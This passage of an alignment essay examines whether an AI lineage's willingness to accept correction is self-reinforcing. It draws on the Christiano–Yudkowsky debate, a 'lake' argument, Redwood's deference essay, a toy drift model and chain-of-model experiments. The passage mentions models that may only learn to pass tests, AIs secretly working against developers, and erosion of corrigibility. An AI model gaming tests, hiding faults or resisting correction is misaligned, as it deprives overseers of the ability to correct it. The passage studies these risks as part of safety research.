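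Christiano replied that perfect imitation was implausible and that the plan didn't rely on it. The plan was to start with weak models that had no harmful goals, combine them without introducing such goals, and have the more capable amplified system inspect its successor's internal workings. Successors could then make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. Christiano conceded that the plan would be in serious trouble if such inspection, or reliable behaviour in rare cases, proved impossible. Both sides therefore expected imperfect copies, but they disagreed about whether the imperfections would damage the disposition to accept correction.

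More recent arguments make the same division. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find, but the lake never reveals the faults that could sink the ship in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Training against a visible fault in an AI may remove its cause or may only teach the model to pass the test, and either way the evidence is gone. The essay concludes that repeated testing and fixing is almost certain to fail. It bases that estimate on imagining hidden faults and judging how plausible they are, a method it concedes can exaggerate the risk.

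Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more hopeful. It describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that take over safety work make each generation better aligned, wiser and more competent than the last. It gives perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance that AIs with a good enough start would manage this, given about a month's lead over outside threats. That figure assumes that the first AIs are not secretly working against their developers. The essay also says it is unclear how such a basin works and how hard it would be to reach.

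### Where a basin would lie

The push-and-pull model can represent this dispute. Let *x* now measure how fully a model accepts and assists correction, with 1 as the designers' target. Instead of a fixed push, suppose that each round of amplification and oversight repairs a fraction *c* of the shortfall before distillation:

$$x_{\text{next}}=(1-\lambda)\big[x+c(1-x)\big]+\lambda p$$

With *λ* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.2, the lineage settles at 0.85 if each round repairs half the shortfall, and at 0.58 if each round repairs a tenth of it. Even if every round repairs the whole shortfall, each successor is at 0.92. In all three cases, the attractor lies between the target and the successor's bias.

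A basin also has an edge. Suppose a model assists correction only while *x* is at least 0.5, so that half the shortfall is repaired each round above this edge and none below it. Lineages that start above the edge then settle at 0.85, and those that start below it fall to 0.2. If each hand-over lost more than about 45 per cent, however, there would be no upper resting point, and even a fully corrigible first model would have descendants that fell below the edge. Christiano claims, roughly, that the edge is far away and *c* is large. Yudkowsky asks how large *λ* is for a property like this one. The lake argument implies that *c* falls to zero once the remaining faults are invisible.

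Chains of models show what determines where an attractor lies, though they can't supply these numbers. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, all the chains began with the same 20 texts, and the attractor for positivity depended on both the model's bias and the repeated instruction. It was lower for the smaller Llama than for four of the other five models, and higher when the instruction was to continue a text or take inspiration from it than when it was to rephrase it. A designer's intention has an effect only through pressures like these. For example, training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity.

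A process intended to push a model in one direction can also push it in the wrong one. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user praised an early refusal as a "clear and firm response", but the model still became more compliant.

None of these models looked for its own faults or helped anyone repair them, so the experiments are not evidence that a corrigible lineage would drift in the same way. But they do weaken the assumption that a lineage will return to what its designers wanted just because it started close to it. To bring it back, some correction has to outweigh the successor's bias in every round, and it has to work on faults that nobody has seen yet.
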